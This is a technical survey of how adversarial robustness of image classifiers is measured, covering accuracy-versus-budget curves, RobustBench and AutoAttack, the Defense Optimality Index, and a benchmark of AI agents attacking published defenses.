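In 2018, Athalye and colleagues included two budget checks in their list of ways to tell whether a defense is merely obstructing the attack's search. Attacks should succeed more often as the budget grows, and they should succeed 100% of the time when it is unlimited. A year later, Carlini and colleagues put the accuracy-versus-budget curve on their evaluation checklist, among the items whose neglect can completely invalidate a robustness claim. They ask defenders to extend the curve to budgets large enough for attacks to succeed on every image. They also warn against following the checklist blindly, because an ineffective defense could satisfy every item and some of the strongest known defenses do not.

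### What the curve plots

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the curve through the smallest perturbation δ* that makes the classifier err on each image. For n test images,

$$\rho^{*}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,\|\delta^{*}(x_i)\|_p>\varepsilon\,\big]$$

An image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack has a distance of zero, so it counts as an error at every budget. The formula gives the same number as the usual definition of robust accuracy, because a classifier is right under every perturbation within ε exactly when the smallest perturbation that causes an error is larger than ε.

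The smallest perturbation that makes a neural network misclassify an image x is usually unknown. An attack finds a perturbation of size d(x), which is at least as large as the smallest one. Putting d(x) into the formula gives the measured curve, which lies on or above the true curve at every budget.

### Two ways to compute it

A minimum-norm attack, such as C&W, returns the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation it found for each image. If it finds no adversarial example for an image, that distance counts as infinite. The tester sorts the distances and, for each threshold ε, computes the fraction of images whose distance is larger than ε. With n images, the curve drops by 1/n at each finite distance.

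A fixed-budget attack, such as PGD, only succeeds or fails at the ε it is given. The obvious approach is to run it on the whole test set once for every budget of interest. Carlini and colleagues mention that a separate binary search for each image takes less computation. With budgets in whole brightness levels, the search could run as follows.

1. If the classifier gets the unaltered image wrong, record a distance of 0 and stop.
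2. Otherwise, find a budget at which the attack succeeds, say 16. The smallest successful budget then lies between 1 and 16.
3. Run the attack halfway between the largest budget known to fail and the smallest known to succeed. Each result halves the remaining range.
4. When those two budgets are one level apart, record the successful one.

If the smallest budget that succeeds on an image is 5, the attack succeeds at 16 and 8, fails at 4, and then succeeds at 6 and 5. That takes five runs, compared with 16 for a sweep of every level.

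The search assumes that an attack that works at a budget of 5 also works at 8. Any adversarial example within 5 is also within 8, but the attack may fail to find one when run at 8. The search then moves to larger budgets and records a distance that is too large. A careful tester therefore keeps the smallest successful perturbation found in any run.

Different attacks can be combined by taking the smallest distance that any of them needs for each image. Suppose one attack needs distances of 3 and 9 on two images, and another needs 8 and 4. At a budget of 5, either attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but together they leave 0%. Scionis and colleagues call the curve drawn from these smallest distances the "attack frontier". Adding another attack can lower this curve but never raise it.

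### An example with five images

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, are tested on the same five images. For A, the smallest successful perturbations are 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14 brightness levels. For B, the smallest successful perturbation is 7 levels on every image.

| Budget | Distances above the budget for A | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 5, 9, 14 | 80% | 100% |
| 4/255 | 5, 9, 14 | 60% | 100% |
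| 8/255 | 9, 14 | 40% | 0% |
| 16/255 | None | 0% | 0% |

The curves cross at 7/255, where B drops from 100% to zero while A is still at 40%. A test at 4/255 alone would correctly put B ahead by 40 points, and a test at 8/255 alone would correctly put A ahead by the same margin. B is an extreme version of the adversarially trained MNIST network, whose accuracy fell sharply just past a budget of 0.3.

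For a single number, Carlini and colleagues suggest the mean or median distance. The median is the budget at which accuracy falls through 50%, and the mean is the area under the curve:

$$\int_0^\infty \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(x_i)$$

A has a mean of 6 and a median of 5. B has a mean and median of 7, so it does better on both, although its accuracy at the usual budget of 8/255 is zero.

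*Wild Patterns* raises the related objection that minimum-norm attacks support guarantees only about an average level of perturbation. This is a fair criticism of papers that report only an average, but it does not apply to the full list of distances, because the whole curve can be computed from that list.

The survey also argues that a real attacker would use the whole budget to make the wrong answer as confident as possible. For an ordinary classifier this makes no difference to the curve, because any wrong answer counts as an error. It matters for detectors such as feature squeezing, which easily catch images that are only just misclassified. The right distance for a detector is the size of the smallest change that both fools the classifier and escapes detection. An attack on the classifier alone doesn't search for that change.

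### Looking up a disputed budget

Suppose B's developers claim full accuracy at 6/255, and a critic publishes an attack that reduces accuracy to zero at 8/255. The developers object that the attack exceeds their budget, and the critic replies that their budget is below the customary limit. B's curve shows 100% accuracy at 6/255 and 0% at 8/255, so both the claim and the critic's result are correct. The critic has not broken the defense, but B offers no protection to readers who need it at 8/255.

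Readers can also use the curve when critics say a claimed budget is too small to matter. If B's developers had reported only its accuracy at 2/255, a reader could follow the curve to the customary budget and see how little of that accuracy remains. Adding an undefended network's curve, as Engstrom and colleagues did, would show how much of the accuracy at 2/255 comes from the defense.

A proper curve of accuracy against ε requires a new search for adversarial perturbations at each budget. Xu and colleagues instead produced their plot for feature squeezing by clipping perturbations they had already found.

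A curve also applies to only one norm. Sharma and Chen complain that an L-infinity limit excludes inconspicuous changes. Addressing that complaint would require a second curve, measured in L1 or L2. Neither curve would show the budget at which people begin to see a different object.

### Shapes that point to a failed attack

True accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so if measured accuracy is higher at 8/255 than at 4/255, the attack has missed adversarial examples that it found at the smaller budget. This happened in one of the tests of AI-Guardian. The only other explanation is chance, which can affect the result if the defense is random or the tester used different images at each budget.

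A flat stretch is weaker evidence of a faulty attack. B's accuracy stays at 100% for every budget below 7/255 even though nothing is wrong with the attack, so the test in Carlini and colleagues' checklist, that a larger budget "strictly increases" attack success, is too strict. Flatness is more suspicious when the attack's settings explain it. For example, an attack that starts at the original image and takes ten steps of one brightness level each cannot change any pixel by more than 10 levels, so raising its budget from 10 to 16 levels has no effect.

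Curves from the algorithms that need less compute cannot show accuracy rising with the budget, however badly the attack performs. A curve drawn from sorted distances or a binary search always falls or stays level, because the number of distances larger than ε cannot grow as ε grows. To check for such a rise, a tester has to run a fixed-budget attack independently at several budgets.

A plateau above zero shows up whichever method is used to compute the curve. Once the budget is large enough to replace an image with one from another class, an attacker can make an accurate classifier err on every image. If the curve levels off at 30%, the attack failed on 30% of the images even though it could have succeeded. Averaging the distances for only the other images would hide these failures.

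The one exception is a plateau caused by the network itself when it gives every image the same answer, as Sharma and Chen's collapsed MNIST networks did.

Carlini and colleagues also give two reference points for less extreme budgets. On CIFAR-10, L-infinity noise of 0.2, or 51 brightness levels, makes most images unrecognizable, so accuracy there should be close to guessing. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so an attacker with a budget of 9 can replace more than half of the digits with real images of other digits. If an otherwise accurate classifier still scores 70% at that budget, the attack has failed.

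### Flattering curves from weak attacks

These checks can show that an attack failed, but a curve that passes them all may still lie far above the true one. Readers cannot tell from the plot alone whether a gentle downward slope reflects a strong defense or a weak attack.

The problem appeared in the 2013 PDF study, where neural networks seemed much more robust than the other detectors. Biggio and colleagues traced the difference to their attack, which followed the slope of the network's output g, a number between 0 and 1. This slope contains the factor g(1 − g), which is only about 0.001 when the network is almost certain that a file is malicious (g = 0.999), so the attack stopped after a few steps for most malicious files. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled each file toward known legitimate ones. This gave the attack a direction to follow where the output was flat, and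 it evaded the networks more often.

A recent defense for ImageNet classifiers shows how large the gap can be. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, place a small set of filters in front of an existing classifier and pick one at random each time it runs. Each filter makes a slight learned change to the image. Training rewards the filters for keeping the classifier's answers correct while making its gradients point in different directions. For two filters with loss gradients g₁ and g₂, the measure of agreement is

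$$\Gamma=\left(\frac{\langle g_1,g_2\rangle}{\|g_1\|_2\,\|g_2\|_2}\right)^2$$

This measure is 1 when the gradients lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. The idea is that an attacker who averages gradients over several filters will get conflicting directions.

The table gives the defended accuracy of ViT-B/16, a standard image classifier, under PGD. In the second column, the attacker knows the classifier but not the filters. In the others, the attacker knows about the filters and averages the gradient over 5, 10 or 20 random runs at each step.

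| Budget | Unaware of the filters | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | Not reported | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 2/255 | 76.13% | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
| 4/255 | 74.66% | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 68.25% | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |
| 16/255 | 62.96% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| 20/255 | 58.62% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

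Against the unaware attacker, accuracy never rises as the budget grows, but it falls only 17.5 points between 2/255 and 20/255. Against an attacker who averages over 20 runs, it falls by more than that between 1/255 and 4/255. At 8/255, Guesmi and Shafique, who developed DRIFT, measured 68% accuracy against the unaware attacker and 18% against the averaging one. They call the unaware attacker's results an "upper bound" and refer readers to their adaptive tests, so the table is not misleading. But anyone who copied only the unaware attacker's results into a comparison of defenses would overstate DRIFT's robustness.

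The curve for 20 runs is probably still too high, because doubling the runs from 10 to 20 lowered accuracy by another 5.8 points at 4/255 and 6.3 points at 8/255. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling an attack's iterations until its success rate stops rising, and the same reasoning applies to the number of runs averaged. The adaptive tests also stop at 8/255, before accuracy reaches zero.

The main results in the paper do not use its strongest attack. In them, ViT-B/16's accuracy at 4/255 against an adaptive attacker is 56.74%, close to the 57.62% with 5 runs and 18 points above the 38.57% with 20 runs. The text also includes an even higher accuracy, 64.17%, from an attack that adds BPDA, which here computes gradients as if the filters were absent. The filters have usable gradients, so BPDA discards information and weakens the attack. An attacker would use the stronger version, so 38.57%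 is the best available upper bound on accuracy at this budget.

With 5 runs at a budget of 1/255, the reported accuracy is also higher than on unaltered images (81.96% versus 80.48%), although an attack should not raise accuracy. Chance could explain this, because the defense is randomized and the test set may have been small. Many of the paper's percentages are exact multiples of 1/189, and if the test set had 189 images, the difference would be about three images.

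A weak attack cannot inflate a certified accuracy curve, such as the one through Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results at increasing radii. For a single classifier, the certified curve is a lower bound on true robust accuracy at each budget, and the curve measured with attacks is an upper bound.

Comparing one defense's certified curve with another's measured curve is much less informative. Guesmi and Shafique list DRIFT's 65.13% accuracy under an L2 attack of size 0.5 beside a smoothed classifier's certified 56.00%, but warn that the figures are not equivalent guarantees. DRIFT's true robust accuracy could be well below 65.13% and the smoothed classifier's well above 56.00%, so either could be more robust.

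## Curves against single-budget benchmarks

Curves have not become the norm, although Carlini and colleagues put them on their evaluation checklist in 2019. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine learning conferences of 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results at a single budget, five at a handful of budgets, and five over a wide range. Three of those last five were about randomized smoothing, which produces a radius for every image and so gives a curve without extra work. Only one paper used attacks to measure complete curves for non-randomized classifiers.

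The count is small and old, but later work shows little sign of change. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) cites a published set of curves and then evaluates its own networks mainly with PGD and AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues still described testing at a single budget as the usual practice.

### Rankings that change with the budget

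Risse and colleagues attacked five small CIFAR-10 networks with PGD. The table gives their results as accuracies. MMR is a training method that pushes decision boundaries away from the training images.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss (KW) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| MMR with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
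| MMR for L1 and L-infinity together | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training comes first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. Researchers have used all three budgets for CIFAR-10, so an advocate of adversarial training could accurately report only the first column, and a rival only the last. The table doesn't compare the methods fairly, because these networks have only two convolutional layers, and Mądry and colleagues' much larger network did far better at 8/255. The accuracies are also upper bounds from one attack, so a stronger attack could reverse the one-point gap at the bottom of the last column.

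Testing at a few budgets instead of one does not fully solve the problem. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two lists of budgets with none in common, there are a dataset and two classifiers for which one classifier wins at every budget on one list and loses at every budget on the other. For example, if one classifier has accuracies of 100%, 60%, 60% and 20% at budgets of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has 80%, 80%, 40% and 40%, the first wins at budgets of 1 and 3 and loses at 2 and 4. In practice the danger is limited, because true accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. Between two tested budgets it must lie between the accuracies at those budgets, so a few budgets are enough if neighboring accuracies are close.

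In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) drew curves for 16 defenses, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, using 15 attacks. They tested defenses at budgets and in norms that the developers had never claimed, and said they did not mean to contradict earlier results. This is a sensible way to publish out-of-budget attacks, because readers are unlikely to mistake the curves for a list of breaks.

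Their main example of a changed order compares Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training with TRADES, a later variant. Both networks were trained at 8/255. TRADES is more accurate at a budget of 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels) and less accurate at 0.15 (about 38). Perturbations of 25 levels can already mislead people about CIFAR-10 images, and the reversal may occur only beyond that point. It is therefore a weak reason to distrust the ranking at 8/255, where TRADES leads by 56.8% to 48.3% under an iterated gradient-sign attack.

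In the same results, the ranking of two defenses reverses at smaller budgets, which Dong and colleagues do not discuss. The defenses are random self-ensemble, which injects noise into a network and averages its predictions, and a network with certified training at 2/255. Under the same iterated attack, the median distance is 0.018 for random self-ensemble and 0.016 for the certified network. At 0.018, or 4.6/255, random self-ensemble therefore still has about 50% accuracy and the certified network has less. At 8/255 the certified network leads by 34.3% to 23.5%, so the two curves must cross between 4.6/255 and 8/255, well within the range that researchers care about.

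Dong and colleagues "strongly advise" researchers to make curves their main measure, but a complete curve from a weak attack can be less useful than one accurate point. Croce and colleagues point out that in a few cases Dong and colleagues' own tests suggest more robustness than the defenders had reported. Mądry and colleagues' network, for instance, has 48.3% accuracy at 8/255 in the curve's data, compared with 45.8% in the original paper.

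### The case for a fixed budget

RobustBench, the public ranking that Croce and colleagues maintain, aims to measure robustness reliably at one budget for each dataset and norm: 8/255 (L-infinity) and 0.5 (L2) for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 (L-infinity) for ImageNet. It tests every entry with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*.

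AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that no earlier attack has broken. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and differ in the loss they maximize. The third, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. The tester has no settings to choose. This matters because many of the failures described above, from Adversarial Logit Pairing to ensemble diversity training, came from attacks with too few steps or poorly chosen step sizes.

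A public ranking that sets the budget in advance also stops defenders from choosing one after they have seen their results. In Risse and colleagues' table, for example, the developers of three different methods could each find a budget at which their method looks good, or at least not bad. Because most entrants train for the ranking's budget, the test measures what they set out to achieve. Croce and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for testing defenses under threat models other than the ones the defenses were trained for, and for using excessively large perturbations.

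For one defense on the ranking, a better search at the same budget greatly lowered the measured accuracy. Its developers had reported 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and Square Attack with 30 restarts reduced it to 7.4%. Croce and colleagues then added an automatic warning for cases where the gradient-free attack does noticeably better than the gradient-based ones, which suggests that the gradients are misleading. Testing at more budgets would not have corrected the original figure, because the original attack was too weak.

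To achieve this reliability, the ranking excludes classifiers with random components, classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, and classifiers that run an optimization for each image they classify. These rules would exclude feature squeezing's rounding, thermometer encoding and stochastic activation pruning.

A fixed budget also gives developers a target. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two networks trained at 0.1, one on MNIST and one on a similar dataset of clothing images, change slope at about 0.1. A training method can move decision boundaries just past the tested budget and score well there without adding much robustness beyond it. Curves let readers see when this has happened, though they don't prevent it.

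### Whether 8/255 is too large

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) call a budget of 8/255 "unrealistically strong" because a simple detector catches nearly every image that AutoAttack produces at that setting. Their detector splits an image into wave patterns of different fineness and passes the strength of each pattern to a random forest, a standard classifier. They attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network and counted an attack as successful only if the altered image fooled the network and escaped the detector.

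The last column of the table is calculated from the F1 scores in their paper, which does not include the column itself. F1 combines missed attacks with false alarms. If the detector is tested on equal numbers of altered and unaltered images and catches a share R of the altered ones, it wrongly rejects a share 2R/F1 − R − 1 of the unaltered ones.

| Attack | Fooled the network | Also escaped the detector | Unaltered images rejected |
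|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 8% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 16% |
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 94% | 10% | 28% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 56% | 15% | 38% |
| C&W, L2 | 100% | 43% | 56% |
| DeepFool (minimum-norm) | 100% | 53% | 42% |

AutoAttack does worse than the two minimum-norm attacks at every budget in the table. Against those two, the detector did no better than chance. It rejected 57% of the C&W images and 56% of the unaltered ones. Even to get its results against AutoAttack at 1/255, the detector had to reject more than a third of unaltered images, which the success rates don't reflect.

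The experiment is good evidence that AutoAttack's images are easy to detect, but RobustBench measures robust accuracy, which covers every perturbation within the budget. An attacker worried about a detector can therefore use a smaller perturbation. AutoAttack leaves conspicuous traces because its search does not penalize them. AutoAttack also did not take the detector into account, and feature squeezing had already shown that testing a detector against such an attack proves little.

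AutoAttack fooled the undefended network on 94% of images at 2/255, so 8/255 was about four times the budget the attack needed. The networks at the top of RobustBench withstand much larger perturbations, so testing them at 2/255 would show little beyond their accuracy on ordinary images.

Lorenz and colleagues add that AutoAttack seems to change images "beyond reasonable class boundaries", but they did not ask people to look at the images. Bartoldson and colleagues asked people and classed only about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images as unrecognizable at a budget of 8/255.

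Their argument about larger photographs partly conflicts with RobustBench's rules. They report that detection improves with resolution, with the detector missing 11% of altered ImageNet pictures at 32 × 32 pixels and under 1% at 128 × 128. Those figures are for 8/255, twice RobustBench's ImageNet budget. At 4/255, the detector missed 27% at the smaller size and 17% at the larger. A version that also uses the network's internal features missed under 1% at both sizes, so a defender who can use those features can still detect the attacks.

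*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on many qualities at once, makes a more practical complaint about 8/255. It cites Lorenz and colleagues, and adds that AutoAttack pushes nearly all networks without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, which leaves almost nothing to compare. Its main results therefore use the one-step gradient sign method and PGD. These weaker attacks spread the scores out, but part of the spread may reflect how hard it is to find adversarial examples for each network, rather than how robust the network is. Running AutoAttack at 1/255 or 0.5/255 would separate the networks while avoiding this problem.

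### Ranking defenses by the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues want to replace the fixed budget with an index computed from the full curve. They tested 30 published networks, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images each, under the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms.

Their method depends on how close an attack comes to the attack frontier, the curve drawn from the smallest perturbation that any available attack finds for each image. They take a measure of this closeness from AttackBench, an earlier benchmark of individual attacks. Let S be the area under the curve that an attack a produces, S* the area under the frontier, and ε₀ the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. With ρ(0) for the accuracy on unaltered images, the Attack Optimality Index is

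$$\text{AOI}(a)=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-S}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-S^{*}}$$

The product ρ(0)ε₀ is the area under the curve for an attack that never succeeds. Suppose accuracy starts at 90% and the frontier reaches zero at 20 brightness levels, making this area 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the area under the frontier is 8 and the area under the attack's curve is 9, the attack has removed 18 − 9 = 9 units out of a possible 18 − 8 = 10, so it scores 90%.

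Running every attack at full length would take too much computation for routine use, so Scionis and colleagues assemble combinations that need less. They start with no attacks. At each step they give more computation to the attack that raises the average index most per additional pass through the network, and they stop at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. They built the combinations on 17 of the networks and checked them on the other 13.

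At 12,000 passes, the combination came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack on all 13 of these networks under L1, on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L-infinity. At the L-infinity budgets AutoAttack was designed for, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, it left accuracies 0.2 points lower on average than the combination did.

These results weaken the argument that curves take too much computation. Under L-infinity, an AutoAttack run at a single budget took up to 6,691 passes per image on the same 13 networks, with the most robust networks taking the most. A complete curve for such a network now takes less computation than two AutoAttack runs. For a fragile network, on which AutoAttack succeeds almost at once, a single-budget run still takes far less computation than a curve.

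### How unstable the rankings are

Scionis and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at ten budgets and ranked the defenses at each. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defenses moved by at least five places. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet defenses moved by at least two.

Both figures overstate the instability for someone using RobustBench. Only five of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks were trained with L2 perturbations, so at least 12 of the 17 that changed places were tested in a norm they had not trained for. Many were also nearly tied, and a count of places moved does not distinguish large changes in robustness from small ones. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5, six of the defenses score between 64.2% and 67.3%, so a change of about three points could move one of them past the other five. On ImageNet, the top three defenses at 4/255 score 53.9%, 53.8% and 53.0%, and with 1,000 test images the difference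 between the first two is a single image.

Some of the reversals are nevertheless large. In Scionis and colleagues' comparison, for example, the network from Wang's group leads the one from Maini's group by about 11 points at an L2 budget of 0.5 but falls behind at larger budgets. Maini's group trained its network against L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbations together, while Wang's group trained against L-infinity alone.

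### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank defenses without naming a budget, Scionis and colleagues construct a defense frontier. For each image they take the network that needs the largest perturbation before it errs, and record that distance. The resulting curve belongs to an imaginary classifier that is as robust on every image as the best real network is on that image. A defense's score, the Defense Optimality Index (DOI), is the area under its own curve divided by the area under this frontier:

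$$\text{DOI}(f)=\frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{def}}}\rho_f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{def}}}\rho_{\text{def}}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}$$

ε_def is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The table compares three pairs of networks, each named after its paper's first author. Accuracies and scores are from the 12,000-pass combination.

| Images, norm and budget | Ahead at that budget | Ahead by DOI |
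|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | Cui, 67.9% to 66.7% | Gowal, 87.7 to 83.8 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | Wang, 70.3% to 58.9% | Maini, 60.4 to 59.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | Rodriguez-Munoz, 54.1% to 54.0% | Singh, 83.9 to 75.0 |

In the ImageNet comparison, the index usefully separates two networks that the single budget leaves tied. But in the L2 comparison, it puts Maini's network slightly ahead of Wang's, even though Wang's is clearly the better choice for a reader who cares about a budget of 0.5.

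The formula is simpler than it looks. No network's distance on any image can exceed the frontier's, so every curve has reached zero by ε_def, and the area under a complete curve is the average distance. The index therefore reduces to

$$\text{DOI}(f)=\frac{\sum_x d(x;f)}{\sum_x \max_g d(x;g)}$$

where d(x; f) is the smallest perturbation found for image x on network f, and g runs over all the networks. The denominator is the same for every defense. Ranking by DOI is thus exactly the same as ranking by average distance, one of the two summaries that Carlini and colleagues had suggested in 2019. The frontier turns the average into a percentage but cannot change the order. If a stronger defense joins the pool, all the other scores shrink by the same factor and their order stays as it was.

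This also settles what becomes of the choice of epsilon. The upper end of the range is harmless, because extending it past ε_def adds nothing to any area. The choice survives in the weighting. Any index of this kind has the form

$$\int_0^\infty w(\varepsilon)\,\rho_f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

for some weight w. RobustBench puts all the weight on one budget, and DOI gives every budget the same weight. Under equal weights, making one image withstand 30 brightness levels instead of 20 counts for as much as making ten images withstand 5 levels instead of 4. Someone worried about barely visible changes would probably prefer the ten images.

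Giving every budget equal weight also raises scores for robustness at budgets where it may be a fault. Gowal's network still classifies two thirds of the images correctly at 8/255, and each of those images keeps adding to its score at larger budgets until the network misclassifies it, even if those budgets can change what people see. A high average can also hide a sudden collapse. In the earlier five-image example, classifier B collapses suddenly but would score 80%, compared with 68% for A.

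A weight that is zero above a stated maximum budget would solve much of this problem. It would reintroduce a choice of epsilon, but readers could see that choice and dispute it.

The index also requires choosing a norm, and that choice changes defenses' ranks more than most changes of budget do. Gowal's network ranks first of 20 under L-infinity, 13th under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2. Scionis and colleagues report a separate ranking for each norm and do not try to merge them.

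Their attacks all follow gradients, so they acknowledge that the scores are not reliable for defenses that obstruct gradients.

The combinations also help a tester compare a new defense with an established one. The tester can draw the new defense's curve with 4,000 passes and stop if it lies below the established defense's 12,000-pass curve everywhere, because more computation can only lower the new curve. This comparison assumes that the established curve is accurate, but a better attack might lower that one too.

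### One budget for every defense in a test of AI agents

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) returned to a fixed budget, this time to test whether AI agents (language models that can write and run code) can attack published defenses on their own. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defenses from 46 papers, and 24 simplified implementations from a course on evaluating robustness. The agent receives the defense's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation limit, and must alter the images within that limit.

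The benchmark's perturbation limit depends only on the dataset, not on what the defense's developers claimed. It is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 0.3 for MNIST. The ImageNet limit is twice the one in RobustBench. The benchmark counts an attack as successful if it reduces accuracy to less than half of that on unaltered images.

Under these rules, an attack can succeed without contradicting the defenders' claims. For example, the certified network in Dong and colleagues' tests was trained for a budget of 2/255 and classified 66.3% of unaltered images correctly. DeepFool reduced its accuracy to 32.9% at 8/255, just under half the original figure. This would count as a success, but it would not affect the network's robustness at 2/255. Carlini and colleagues warn that a success is not a definitive break, because they may have used poor settings or simplified versions of some defenses.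 They do not mention the difference in budgets.

The uniform perturbation limit does little harm to comparisons between agents, because every agent faces the same task. It would matter if someone quoted the results as the share of published defenses that are broken.

In the March 2025 version of the paper by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), the best agent on the real-world code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and defeated 11 of the 51 implementations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the simplified ones, defeating 18 of 24. In the conference version that July, Claude Opus 4 defeated 30% of the real-world defenses, and the strongest combination of agents defeated 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. All of these models are well over a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

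The benchmark's design allows for more than one perturbation budget. The budget is one of the agent's inputs, and the most effective agents write attack programs that someone could rerun at other budgets. This would give a curve of accuracy against budget for every defense in the collection, including its accuracy at the budget its developers claimed.
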